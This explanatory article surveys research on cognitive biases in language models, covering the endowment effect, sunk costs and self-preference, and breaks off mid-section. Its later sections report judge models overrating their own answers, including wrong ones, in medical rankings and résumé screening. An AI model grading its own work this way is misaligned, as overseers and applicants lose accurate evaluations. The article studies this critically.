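Experimenters can test a model for the endowment effect by telling it in the prompt that it owns something. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, did this with a mug, a notebook, a travel umbrella and other small items. In one prompt, they described a plain white coffee mug, told the model that it had just been given the mug, and asked for the minimum price it would accept to sell it. In the other, they told the model that it did not own the mug and asked for the maximum price it would pay. The gap is the average selling price minus the average buying price, and it is positive if the model shows the endowment effect.

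Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, would sell for $5.17 on average and buy for $7.89, a gap of −$2.72. Among the students at the University of British Columbia, the gap between the median selling and buying prices for a mug was +$5.00. The gap was also negative in the other models that Tak and colleagues tested, including a larger Qwen model and versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. All of these are open models well behind the strongest ones of 2026.

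### Why sell for less than one would pay?

Tak and colleagues first suspected that the models treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted. To check, they wrote two more selling prompts. In one, the model had bought the item and now wanted to get rid of it, and Qwen3-4B's selling price was $3.84. In the other, the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy, and the selling price was $4.13. The wording changed the price somewhat, but both prices were far below the buying price of $7.89.

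They also suggest that post-training for helpfulness leads models to name a fair price rather than the best price for themselves. That could explain the low selling prices, but not the whole gap. Someone who thinks $6 is fair for a mug would name $6 as both buyer and seller, so there would be no gap. To produce a negative gap, a model would have to be generous to the other party in both roles.

The words "minimum" and "maximum" may be a simpler explanation. If a model has learned that plain mugs cost between $5 and $8, "minimum" could steer it to the bottom of that range and "maximum" to the top, whoever owns the mug. An experimenter could avoid both words by copying Knetsch's experiment, in which people could swap a mug for chocolate or the reverse. If the model kept whichever item it started with, it would show an endowment effect without naming any prices.

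### Earlier tests

The first results had looked much more like human behavior. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Because it tended to avoid answering questions about money, they asked it to take the perspective of a coin collector who found a very rare coin two years ago and has just found an identical one. A museum asks for one of the two, and the collector agrees. The model was asked which coin the collector should give.

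GPT-3.5 kept the older coin in 37 of 40 trials, as did 34 of 40 people. The model's most common reason was the older coin's "sentimental value", and most of the people mentioned attachment, nostalgia or a sense of connection. But the collector owned both coins, so the test compared owning a coin for a long time with owning it for a short time, rather than with not owning it. And because the prompt asked for a collector's perspective, a model would give the same answer if it were only predicting what a collector would say.

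A year later, a much broader set of tests found almost no endowment effect. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 pairs of management decisions. The two versions of each decision differed only in the detail that should trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, where zero meant the detail made no difference. GPT-4o scored 0.60 for anchoring (being swayed by an arbitrary number) but only 0.06 for the endowment effect, which was among the weakest biases across all the models. On average, the models also preferred change to keeping things as they were, whereas about nine in ten of Knetsch's students kept what they had.

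### Do larger models become more human?

Tak and colleagues' negative gap might not carry over to larger models. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen classic questions. On the six questions about preferences, the larger and newer models tended to make more of the inconsistent choices that people make. Anthropic's Claude 2 mostly answered like people on one of the six, and Claude 3 Opus on four. The other ten questions were about beliefs, such as how likely an event is, and the larger and newer models answered more of these correctly. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

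One of the preference questions shows that changing the amount a model starts with can change its choice, even when the possible final amounts are the same. In the first version, the model has been given $1,000 and must choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000. In the second, it has been given $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both versions offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first version and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 trials, while Llama 3 70B always took the certain amount.

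A selling price reflects a preference, so this pattern suggests that larger models would be more prone to the endowment effect. But none of Bini and colleagues' questions involved owning an object. The closest question was about loss aversion, and the largest models gave different answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human answer in 88% of trials and Claude 3 Opus in 66%, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B never did.

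More recent models show little loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine chatbot models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between guaranteed sums and gambles. They estimated the loss-aversion factor, λ, at between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. Under Ericson and Fuster's rule for swapping a mug for a pen, with η = 1, these values imply that the pen would have to be worth roughly 0.94 to 1.3 times as much to a model as the mug, compared with 1.5 times for a person. If loss aversion is the main cause of the endowment effect, most of these models should show a weak effect or none.

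Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how gains and losses would feel, though they don't take the answers as evidence that models feel anything. Eight of the nine generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom.

If models gave gains more weight than losses when setting prices, they would produce the negative gap that Tak and colleagues found. A buyer gains a mug and loses money, so the extra weight on gains raises the price she will pay. It also lowers the price a seller will accept, since he gains money and loses a mug. However, most of this asymmetry disappeared when the models made choices instead of rating feelings, so it may not affect prices either.

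### Money already spent

People can also stick with something because of what they have already spent on it, which is called the sunk-cost effect. A company that has spent $10 million developing a product that is now failing can't get the money back, so only future costs and returns should matter when it decides whether to continue. Escalation of commitment is the broader tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action, whether because of the money already spent or for other reasons, such as to avoid admitting a mistake.

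Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, looked for escalation in o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They adapted a classic business exercise in which a finance executive gives $10 million to one of a company's two divisions, then sees the results five years later and splits another $20 million between the divisions. People give a failing division the most when they chose it themselves. The model gave a failing division less when it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million on average) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million). A division that had done well got about $14 million in either case.

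In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. In 500 trials, it never supported his plan to put more money into a failing division. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because the model also supported only 12.6% of his plans to move money out of a failing division and only 5.6% of his plans to keep investing in a successful one.

Escalation appeared in the third study, where two model agents discussed the investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was the vice-president and the other an adviser, and in 99.2% when they were equals. These figures need checking because the paper's averages are inconsistent. It gives the average share of the money that went to the consumer products division as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, but 0.487 overall. Since the groups were almost equal in size,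 the overall average should be about 0.73.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played an executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. He was getting divorced, had a child's college fees to pay, and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. The study didn't include an executive without this history for comparison, and he also had a financial reason to support the division. The result shows that o4-mini can play a man with strong motives to keep investing, but not that past investment itself influenced the model.

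A more direct test found little or no effect of past spending. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, business decisions with and without a sentence about money already spent. The sentence made no difference to how often the model chose to continue in nine of twelve conditions, and changed it by at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. The difference in people is about 35 points. Bose also cites tests by Pagliaro in which eight models showed a weak or negligible effect.

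But Bose also told the models that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A mild bias would rarely overcome advice that clear. A more sensitive test would make the two options about equally attractive, so that even a small effect of past spending could change the decision.

### Models have read about these experiments

The mug experiments and the sunk-cost effect appear in many textbooks, articles and blogs. Models learn from such texts, so a model that gives the human answer may be repeating a result from its training data. Bose designed his experiments to distinguish this repetition from a bias that appears without any cue to the known results.

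He varied the framing and the content of the task independently. In the named version, the prompt told the model which experiment it was taking part in, while the unnamed version presented the same task as routine work. The content was either the textbook original or an invented equivalent with the same structure. He ran each of the four combinations with no assigned personality, a cooperative one and a sceptical one.

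His clearest example is Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a person has to say which of three lines matches another in length after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors in about 37% of these trials. In the invented version, the model matched strings of symbols instead of lines. Without a personality, gpt-oss-120B went along with the wrong answer at these rates.

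| | Experiment unnamed | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

When the model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's, so it had not misjudged the lines. It conformed only when the prompt named the experiment. Bose points out that the model may also treat the name "conformity experiment" as an instruction to conform. He suggests giving the task a wrong name to see whether the model follows the name or the task.

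Testing with invented content can also show when a model is reciting a known result. When the experiment was named and a prompt described the model as warm and cooperative, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but in only 3.8% with the invented symbols. A researcher who used only the lines could have reported that the model conforms about as often as people do.

But invented content isn't a complete safeguard. Bose also tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. When he named the experiment, the effect was stronger with an invented scenario (0.79) than with the textbook one (0.62). When he didn't name it, the effect was close to zero in both. The model may have learned the general pattern and applied it, since it could not have recited a result for a scenario that was new to it.

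New content can also change the task. The model ignored arbitrary numbers when it knew the true quantity, but its estimates stayed close to them when the quantity was invented. This may have been sensible, since it had no other information. A mug experiment with an invented object would have the same problem, because the model would not know what the object usually costs.

Bose tested conformity on three models but ran the other four experiments, including the one on sunk costs, only on gpt-oss-120B. The framing test used only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario. His results show that naming an experiment can produce a human-like result, but not how often this happens in other models.

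Bini and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their twelve models a summary of prospect theory, the account of human choice that includes loss aversion, and told them to avoid the mistakes it describes. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and human-like answers rose by about 20%. The models may have copied the pattern in the summary, as Yechiam and Tarabeih would expect.

Recitation can't explain Tak and colleagues' result, however. A plain coffee mug is the most famous object in this literature, and a model that repeated the textbook finding would ask more as a seller than it offered as a buyer, but the models did the opposite. GPT-3.5 is also unlikely to have recited its result on the coin collector's dilemma, because the dilemma was new. But people often write about the sentimental value of old possessions, and a model can learn from such writing without having read about any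 experiment.

A model's familiarity with an experiment can also hide a bias. Suri and colleagues had planned to use a well-known puzzle about a woman called Linda, which asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second option can't be more likely, but most people choose it, and so did ChatGPT at first. One of the researchers posted about this on social media, and the next day ChatGPT gave the correct answer. The researchers suspect that further training had corrected the error. A model could likewise have learned to ignore sunk costs in the standard examples, although gpt-oss-120B also ignored them in Bose's invented projects.

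### Can a model own a mug?

A model doesn't gain or lose a mug or money, whatever price it gives. The hunters who priced a duck habitat also had nothing to gain or lose, but they still asked for far more than they would pay. So the lack of real stakes doesn't by itself explain why the models showed no endowment effect. The hunters did know from experience what it is like to lose something, while a model has only been trained on text about it.

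How much this matters depends on what causes the endowment effect in people. If the cause is loss aversion, a prompt may be enough to produce the effect in a model, since the question about $1,000 and $2,000 shows that one sentence can provide the starting point that loss aversion needs. But if the cause is attachment to the object, the effect is less likely to carry over, because a model is unlikely to become attached to a mug that exists only in one sentence of one conversation.

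Telling a model that it owns something may also be a weak cue, as telling it that it wrote a patch was in Khullar and colleagues' experiments. An experimenter could instead let a model win the mug over several turns of a game, much as Kahneman and colleagues' students won their chocolate bars, and then offer to swap the mug for something else.

Some models already manage real possessions that belong to someone else. Marks and Vollberg mention that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them through dedicated accounts. An experimenter could randomly give two such agents different shares of equal value and offer each the chance to swap. If both agents usually kept the shares they started with, their customers could lose money through an endowment effect, even if ownership meant nothing to the agents.

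## Do models prefer their own writing, and how much of that is bias?

Developers often have models judge their own answers against those of other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and Claude Opus 5 put its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time. The other seven judges also ranked Claude's answers highly, placing them about second out of eight on average, ahead of any other model's. A model that writes the best answers should usually vote for itself, so we can't tell how much of a high self-voting rate is bias without knowing how good the answers are.

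### Separating bias from merit

Suppose a judge model compares its own answers with a rival's, and an answer key shows that its own is the better one in 60% of cases. A perfect judge would vote for itself 60% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the judge's actual rate of self-voting minus this accuracy, and they split it into two parts:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit.

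Unearned credit is the rate at which the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is the rate at which it votes against its own answer when that answer is better. If the judge in the example votes for itself 40% of the time when it is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right, then

bias = 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

This judge votes for itself 70% of the time, 10 percentage points more than its answers deserve.

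A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because the two parts can cancel. If the same judge overlooked its own better answers 27% of the time instead of 10%, its bias would be almost zero, but it would make more mistakes.

The formula can also give a large bias when authorship makes no difference to the judge's votes. A judge that votes by coin toss picks itself half the time, so its unearned credit and its unrecognised merit are both 0.5. If its answers are better in only 10% of cases, its bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. If they are better in 90% of cases, its bias is −0.40. So among models that can't tell good answers from bad, a weak one will seem biased towards itself and a strong one against itself.

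Many questions have no answer key. In its place, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined votes of three other models, called gold judgments. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. The gold judgments favored its answers 54.5% of the time, so if anything it slightly underrated itself. The gold judgments are a rough standard, matching people's choices 74% of the time on 100 questions where people also compared two models' answers.

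By this measure, small models looked far more biased than large ones. (The number in a model's name gives its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.) When compared against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold judges did, and the 14B version only 2.1 points more often. But a model that picked at random would also score 41.7 points if the gold judges preferred its answers about 8% of the time.

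### Questions with an answer key

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a separate team, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), avoided gold judges by using tasks with checkable answers: 500 maths problems, 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions and a set of short programming tasks. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The judging models saw each pair without names and in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

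Models that solved more problems voted for their own answers more often, but they were also better judges. Most of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were justified. When exactly one of the two answers was right and the model voted for its own, that answer was right 97% of the time in maths and about 85% of the time in both factual questions and code.

That share is high partly because strong models are rarely wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at the unearned credit in the formula, the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own wrong answer in 86% of these cases in maths, 73% for factual questions and 63% for code. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, did so in only 30% of the maths cases. Across the eleven models, those that made fewer mistakes tended to choose their own wrong answers in a larger share of these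 cases, though the pattern was weaker for code.

The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one for each opponent. The rate was 100% against each of the five weakest opponents, but those rates come from few cases, because Qwen2.5-72B rarely failed a problem that one of them had solved. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test, they got 54% from 20 cases.

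### Would the judge have backed somebody else's mistake?

Even a reliable measure of how much unearned credit a judge gives its own answers wouldn't show whether it favours its own work or can't solve the problem. Roytburg and colleagues therefore count as self-preference only how much more often a judge votes for its own mistakes than for other models' mistakes.

To measure that excess, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, kept the rival's correct answer, and asked the judge to vote again. They applied this check to four earlier studies, including the two by teams led by researchers named Chen, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On tasks without an answer key, such as following instructions or summarising news, they counted an answer as "worse" if other models judged it inferior to the rival's.

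Some of their results are below. The percentages are the average probability that the judge gave to each vote.

| Judge and task | Cases | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, following instructions | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
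| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 2,038 | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 129 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual questions | 210 | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose at random, or nearly at random. It gave half its vote to worse answers regardless of who had written them, which explains its very high score in *Beyond the Surface*.

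Roytburg and colleagues' summary figure, 89.6%, is the share of measured self-preference that their control explained away, leaving about a tenth. Their abstract reads as if the findings that survived the control cover 89.6% of all the self-preference. But their introduction attributes 89.6% of it to the judges' uncertainty, and their conclusion says that only 10.4% exceeds the control. Their results confirm the second reading. For each judge and task, they report how far the measured self-preference fell once they subtracted the vote for another model's mistake. The simple average of these falls is 89.6% if the four results on news summaries are left out.

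On average, the judges in those 50 results voted for their own worse answers 39% of the time, about 5 percentage points more often than they voted for other models' worse answers.

These averages combine judges that behave differently. Where a judge preferred other models' mistakes to its own, the fall is larger than 100%, and such results cancel out others with a real excess. Of all 54 results, 28 still showed a statistically significant excess after the check, when chance alone would produce about three. Some judges had no self-preference, while a few gave their own mistakes over 20 points more than they gave other models' mistakes, so the 89.6% doesn't show that models in general have only a trace of it.

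The check also reverses the conclusion about size. On the instruction-following task, the excess rose with model size, from −0.2 points for the 0.5B Qwen model to 4.9 for the 7B, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. It makes sense that the smallest models showed no excess, because a judge has to be able to tell two answers apart before it can favour one. *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a Tech Times press report, describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which more capable models were no less prone to self-preference and sometimes more so.

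The method's weak point is that, although both bad answers lost to the rival's answer, one may have lost by much more. This probably explains GPT-4's negative result on news summaries, since the substitute summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than GPT-4's own. The same problem could produce a positive result, because a strong model's wrong answer may be more convincing than a weak model's, and any judge might then vote for it more often.

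### Eight judges and 620 medical questions

Ansari and colleagues had different judges assess the same answers, unlike Roytburg and colleagues, who kept the judge the same and changed the answer. They also used models about two years newer than Roytburg's. They took 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked on a clinical information platform, and had two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer all of them. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, with the answers anonymised and in random order.

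For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the answer's own writer. All eight judges read the same text, so being good does not by itself raise an answer's score in this comparison. On average, the judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the outside judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). Correcting for the order in which the answers appeared did not change this result.

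| Model | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place outside judges gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

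(The average places follow from the reported differences and from how often each model ranked itself above a competitor.)

The outside judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers just below the middle of the field, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them near the top. The smaller Qwen model also favoured its own answers, but only slightly. It ranked them above a competitor's only 19% of the time, and the outside judges ranked them even lower.

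Ansari and colleagues conclude that the size of the bias depends on the judge and doesn't track the quality of the judge's own answers. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is not a fair test of this, because an answer that the outside judges put second can rise by only one place. Its difference of 0.97 is therefore almost the largest it could have shown. A longer list of answers, or more competitors as good as Opus, would leave room for a larger difference.

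The judges also scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and these scores differ from the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside judges did, yet it ranked them above 94% of competing answers. Presumably it marks all answers strictly. Raw scores mix a judge's strictness with its self-preference, and a ranking avoids this because a judge can't put every answer near the bottom.

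In a second experiment, the eight models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, and then ranked the transcripts. The judges again favoured their own work, by 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation they read. Qwen3.5 122B came first overall when the judges read only two turns, and last when they read all eight turns. At every transcript length, it ranked its own conversations higher than the outside judges did.

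### Favouritism or shared standards?

A model could rank its own answers higher without favouritism, because it wrote them to fit its own idea of a good answer. For example, one model may give a doctor a single clear recommendation, while another lists every alternative with a source for each. If each model ranks answers by the standard it wrote to, each will rank its own higher. Chen and Risen's objection applies here too, because what a model writes, like what a person chooses, reveals what it already preferred.

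As a check, Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked for a ranking by overall quality on 100 of the questions. The difference was 1.26 places, about the same as before, so the criteria didn't cause it. But this can't rule out shared standards, because a judge falls back on its own standards when it has no criteria, and even with them it has to decide what counts as complete.

Their comparison of model families is more informative, since models from the same company presumably share some of their training and so some of their standards. On average, the two judges from the writer's family ranked an answer 1.27 places higher than the six other judges did. The researchers say this comparison can't separate a preference for one's own answers from a preference for the family's, because the family's average includes the writer's own ranking.

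Even so, most of the effect seems to come from something that models in the same family share, such as standards or style, and only a little from the judge having written that particular answer. If only the writer favoured the answer, averaging its ranking with that of an impartial model from the same family would have halved the difference, to about 0.6, but the difference didn't shrink at all. If the 1.27 is a plain average over the two judges, the related models must have favoured the answers by about 1.2 places and the writers by about 1.4.

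The outside judges may be wrong or unfair, but the models as a group still overrated their own answers. In any single correct order, the eight answers to a question take places 1 to 8, which average 4.5. The models placed their own answers at 3.4 on average, about 1.1 places too high, whatever the correct order is. This conclusion fails only if there is no correct order and each model's ranking is a matter of taste. That is plausible for some differences, such as length, but harder to believe of medical answers in general, because some give better advice than others.

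We can't tell from the arithmetic which models were wrong. If doctors also rank GPT-5.6 Sol's answers near the top, then its high rating of them was correct and the seven outside judges were mistaken. Ansari and colleagues have begun but not finished a blind review by doctors.

An answer key removes disputes over taste, but a model can still make the same mistake when it solves a problem and when it checks its solution. If it misremembers a formula, for example, it will use the wrong formula both times.

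Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, the excess for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 12.8 points to 7.9. It fell by the same amount when the substitutes came only from the two models closest to it in ability. For Qwen2.5-32B, the excess stayed at about 12 points when the substitutes had the same wrong answer, but fell to 4 when they came from models of similar ability. Shared mistakes and more convincing errors therefore explain part of the larger models' excess, but not all of it, at least for Qwen2.5-72B. The rest may not be favouritism either, because two models can reach the same wrong answer in different words, and the judge may prefer the wording it would have used itself. Testing that requires experiments on what triggers the preference.

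Product comparisons that rely on a judge model are skewed whichever explanation is right. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found that OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the only judge of these 620 questions, its own answers would have seemed among the best available. With the seven other judges, they look average, which is one argument for mixed panels.

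### Job applications and office work

Employers now use language models to screen résumés that applicants have polished with language models. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, and had seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each write their own version of every résumé. Each model then judged its own versions against the originals. After controlling for content quality, the researchers estimated the models' bias towards their own versions at 67% to 82% for most of the models, with GPT-4o at the top of that range.

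They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. If a person's own résumé had a 10% chance, the model's version would have about a 12% to 16% chance. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

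A model that prefers its own résumés to human-written ones might like any polished, machine-written résumé, so comparisons between models are a better test of self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés over those of Llama 3.3 70B by 69% and over those of GPT-4o by 28%. But neither Llama 3.3 70B nor GPT-4o, which had the strongest bias against human writing, consistently preferred its own résumés to other models'. "Self-preference" is therefore probably the wrong term for these two. An applicant screened by GPT-4o might do just as well with a different model's help.

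Human employers may share some of this preference for polished résumés. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and others in which help from an algorithm improved the writing in people's résumés and led to more of them being hired. That doesn't make the practice fair to an equally qualified applicant who writes without help.

Unearned credit matters most where a model's work is often worse than a person's, as it still is in some office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models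 met the standard, including the two newer ones in its title.

Epoch gave these scores, not the models, so they don't show whether the models would overrate their own work. But a model comparing its report with a staff member's would probably often have the worse one, which leaves plenty of room for unearned credit. To measure this, Epoch could have models make the comparison, then run Roytburg and colleagues' check by replacing the judge's report with an equally flawed one from a different model and comparing that with the same human report.

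## Is it the label, the style or the conversation that produces the preference?

When a judge model favours its own answer, it could be responding to its usual style, to a label or name that identifies the author, or to the answer's position in one of its own turns. These cues often occur together, so researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed in 2024 that judges favour text that is familiar to them (low in perplexity), which includes most of their own answers. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that Wataoka and colleagues showed that judges score low-perplexity text higher whoever wrote it.

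Later work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) measured how strongly a judge's preference between two answers, sometimes in different languages, correlated with the difference in their perplexity. The correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge chose an English answer more readily when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English. However, the experiment compared languages and did not test whether a judge prefers its own text.

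Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether familiarity explains self-preference. Judge models checked answers against lists of yes-or-no requirements, and the researchers counted how often each judge passed a requirement that the answer had failed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own answers by its error rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For nine open models, they repeated the comparison using only the quarter of texts most familiar to each judge, as measured by low perplexity. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio for these texts should have been about 1. It was 0.94 for following instructions and 1.03 for medical conversations, but 1.48 for code. This controls for familiarity only roughly, because the judge's own texts may still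 be the most familiar ones within that quarter, but familiarity doesn't seem to fully explain self-preference in code.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judges compared them. When that style was "attractive", the measured bias of Llama 3.1 8B without post-training fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Style probably explains some of the drop, but a judge that guesses would also show less measured bias if the rewriting made the two answers more equal in quality.

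A model that prefers a certain style also does not necessarily prefer its own. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and others in which five models described products, research papers and films that people had also described. The same five models then chose between a human's and a model's description of each item. They picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

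Żatuchin tested whether each model chose its own descriptions more often than the other four models chose them. On products, models chose their own description over the human one 78.8% of the time, and another model's description over the human one 77.5% of the time. Across all three sets, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. An advantage of more than about four points is unlikely given the data. The models dated from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and none had to choose between its own text and another model's. Still, the result fits the résumé experiments, in which GPT-4o strongly preferred machine-written text to human writing but did not consistently prefer its own text to other models'.

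### Recognised text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that models favour their own text because they recognise it. As evidence, they used three models and summaries of news articles to show that the better a model was at picking out its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

A reader's comment on an online post about the work, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, suggests a simpler explanation. To mark an answer, a judge model in effect answers the question itself and compares the results. Two runs of one model agree more often than runs of two different models, so the judge marks its own answer correct more often. The same would happen if a person sat an exam twice and marked the first paper during the second sitting.

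Żatuchin applies similar reasoning to an experiment by Tan and others. Four models each answered questions with the help of two passages, one found by a search and one written by a model. They favoured the model-written passage 14.8 points more strongly when they had written it themselves. But a model's own passage repeats what the model would say anyway, so this experiment can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text that matches its existing answers.

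It is also unclear how well models recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models had to identify which of the ten had written a text, and their answers were close to random. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues tested up to 21 models and found that success depends heavily on the question format. Models were better at picking their own text from a pair than at judging whether a single text was theirs.

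But a model can pick its own text correctly without recognising it. St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to pick whichever text they consider better. The judges were nearly always right when the other text came from a model with a much lower rating, based on people's votes. They did worse than chance against a much higher-rated model, because they picked its text as their own. Relying only on their own style wouldn't explain scores below chance. Against equally rated models, most judges still did somewhat better than chance, so some of them probably do recognise something about their own text.

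This weakens the argument that recognition causes preference. If a judge says it wrote a text because it rates the text highly, it will prefer the texts it claims even if recognition plays no part. Pombal and colleagues' results have the same problem. Their judges overrated their own code when they identified it as theirs (a ratio of 1.88) but not when they failed to identify it (0.72). A judge that mistakes broken code for working code may both pass it and claim it. For instruction following, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.09, a difference that could be chance.

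To test the cause, St. Amand and colleagues trained models to identify certain texts as their own, then used them as judges. After training to identify its own text, gpt-oss-20b ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before. After training to identify a Qwen model's text as its own, it ranked that model's answers 1.14 places higher. The Qwen model, trained to identify gpt-oss-120B's text as its own, ranked that text 0.33 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed the opposite effect, ranking its own answers lower after training to identify its own text.

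The researchers see the redirected preference as evidence that authorship matters, and not just a better ability to recognise style. That is plausible, but the training also rewarded the model for picking one style when it saw two answers side by side. The model may have carried this habit into judging. The effect was largest when the training format was closest to the judging task, as one would expect if it had. A stricter test would train a control model to pick the same texts in answer to a neutral question, such as which of the two belongs to "group A".

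### A label with no style behind it

Every text has a style, so Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, had models select story elements instead of writing a story. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, they gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model had to select the 20 most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The resulting 300 selections differed only in which sentences they contained.

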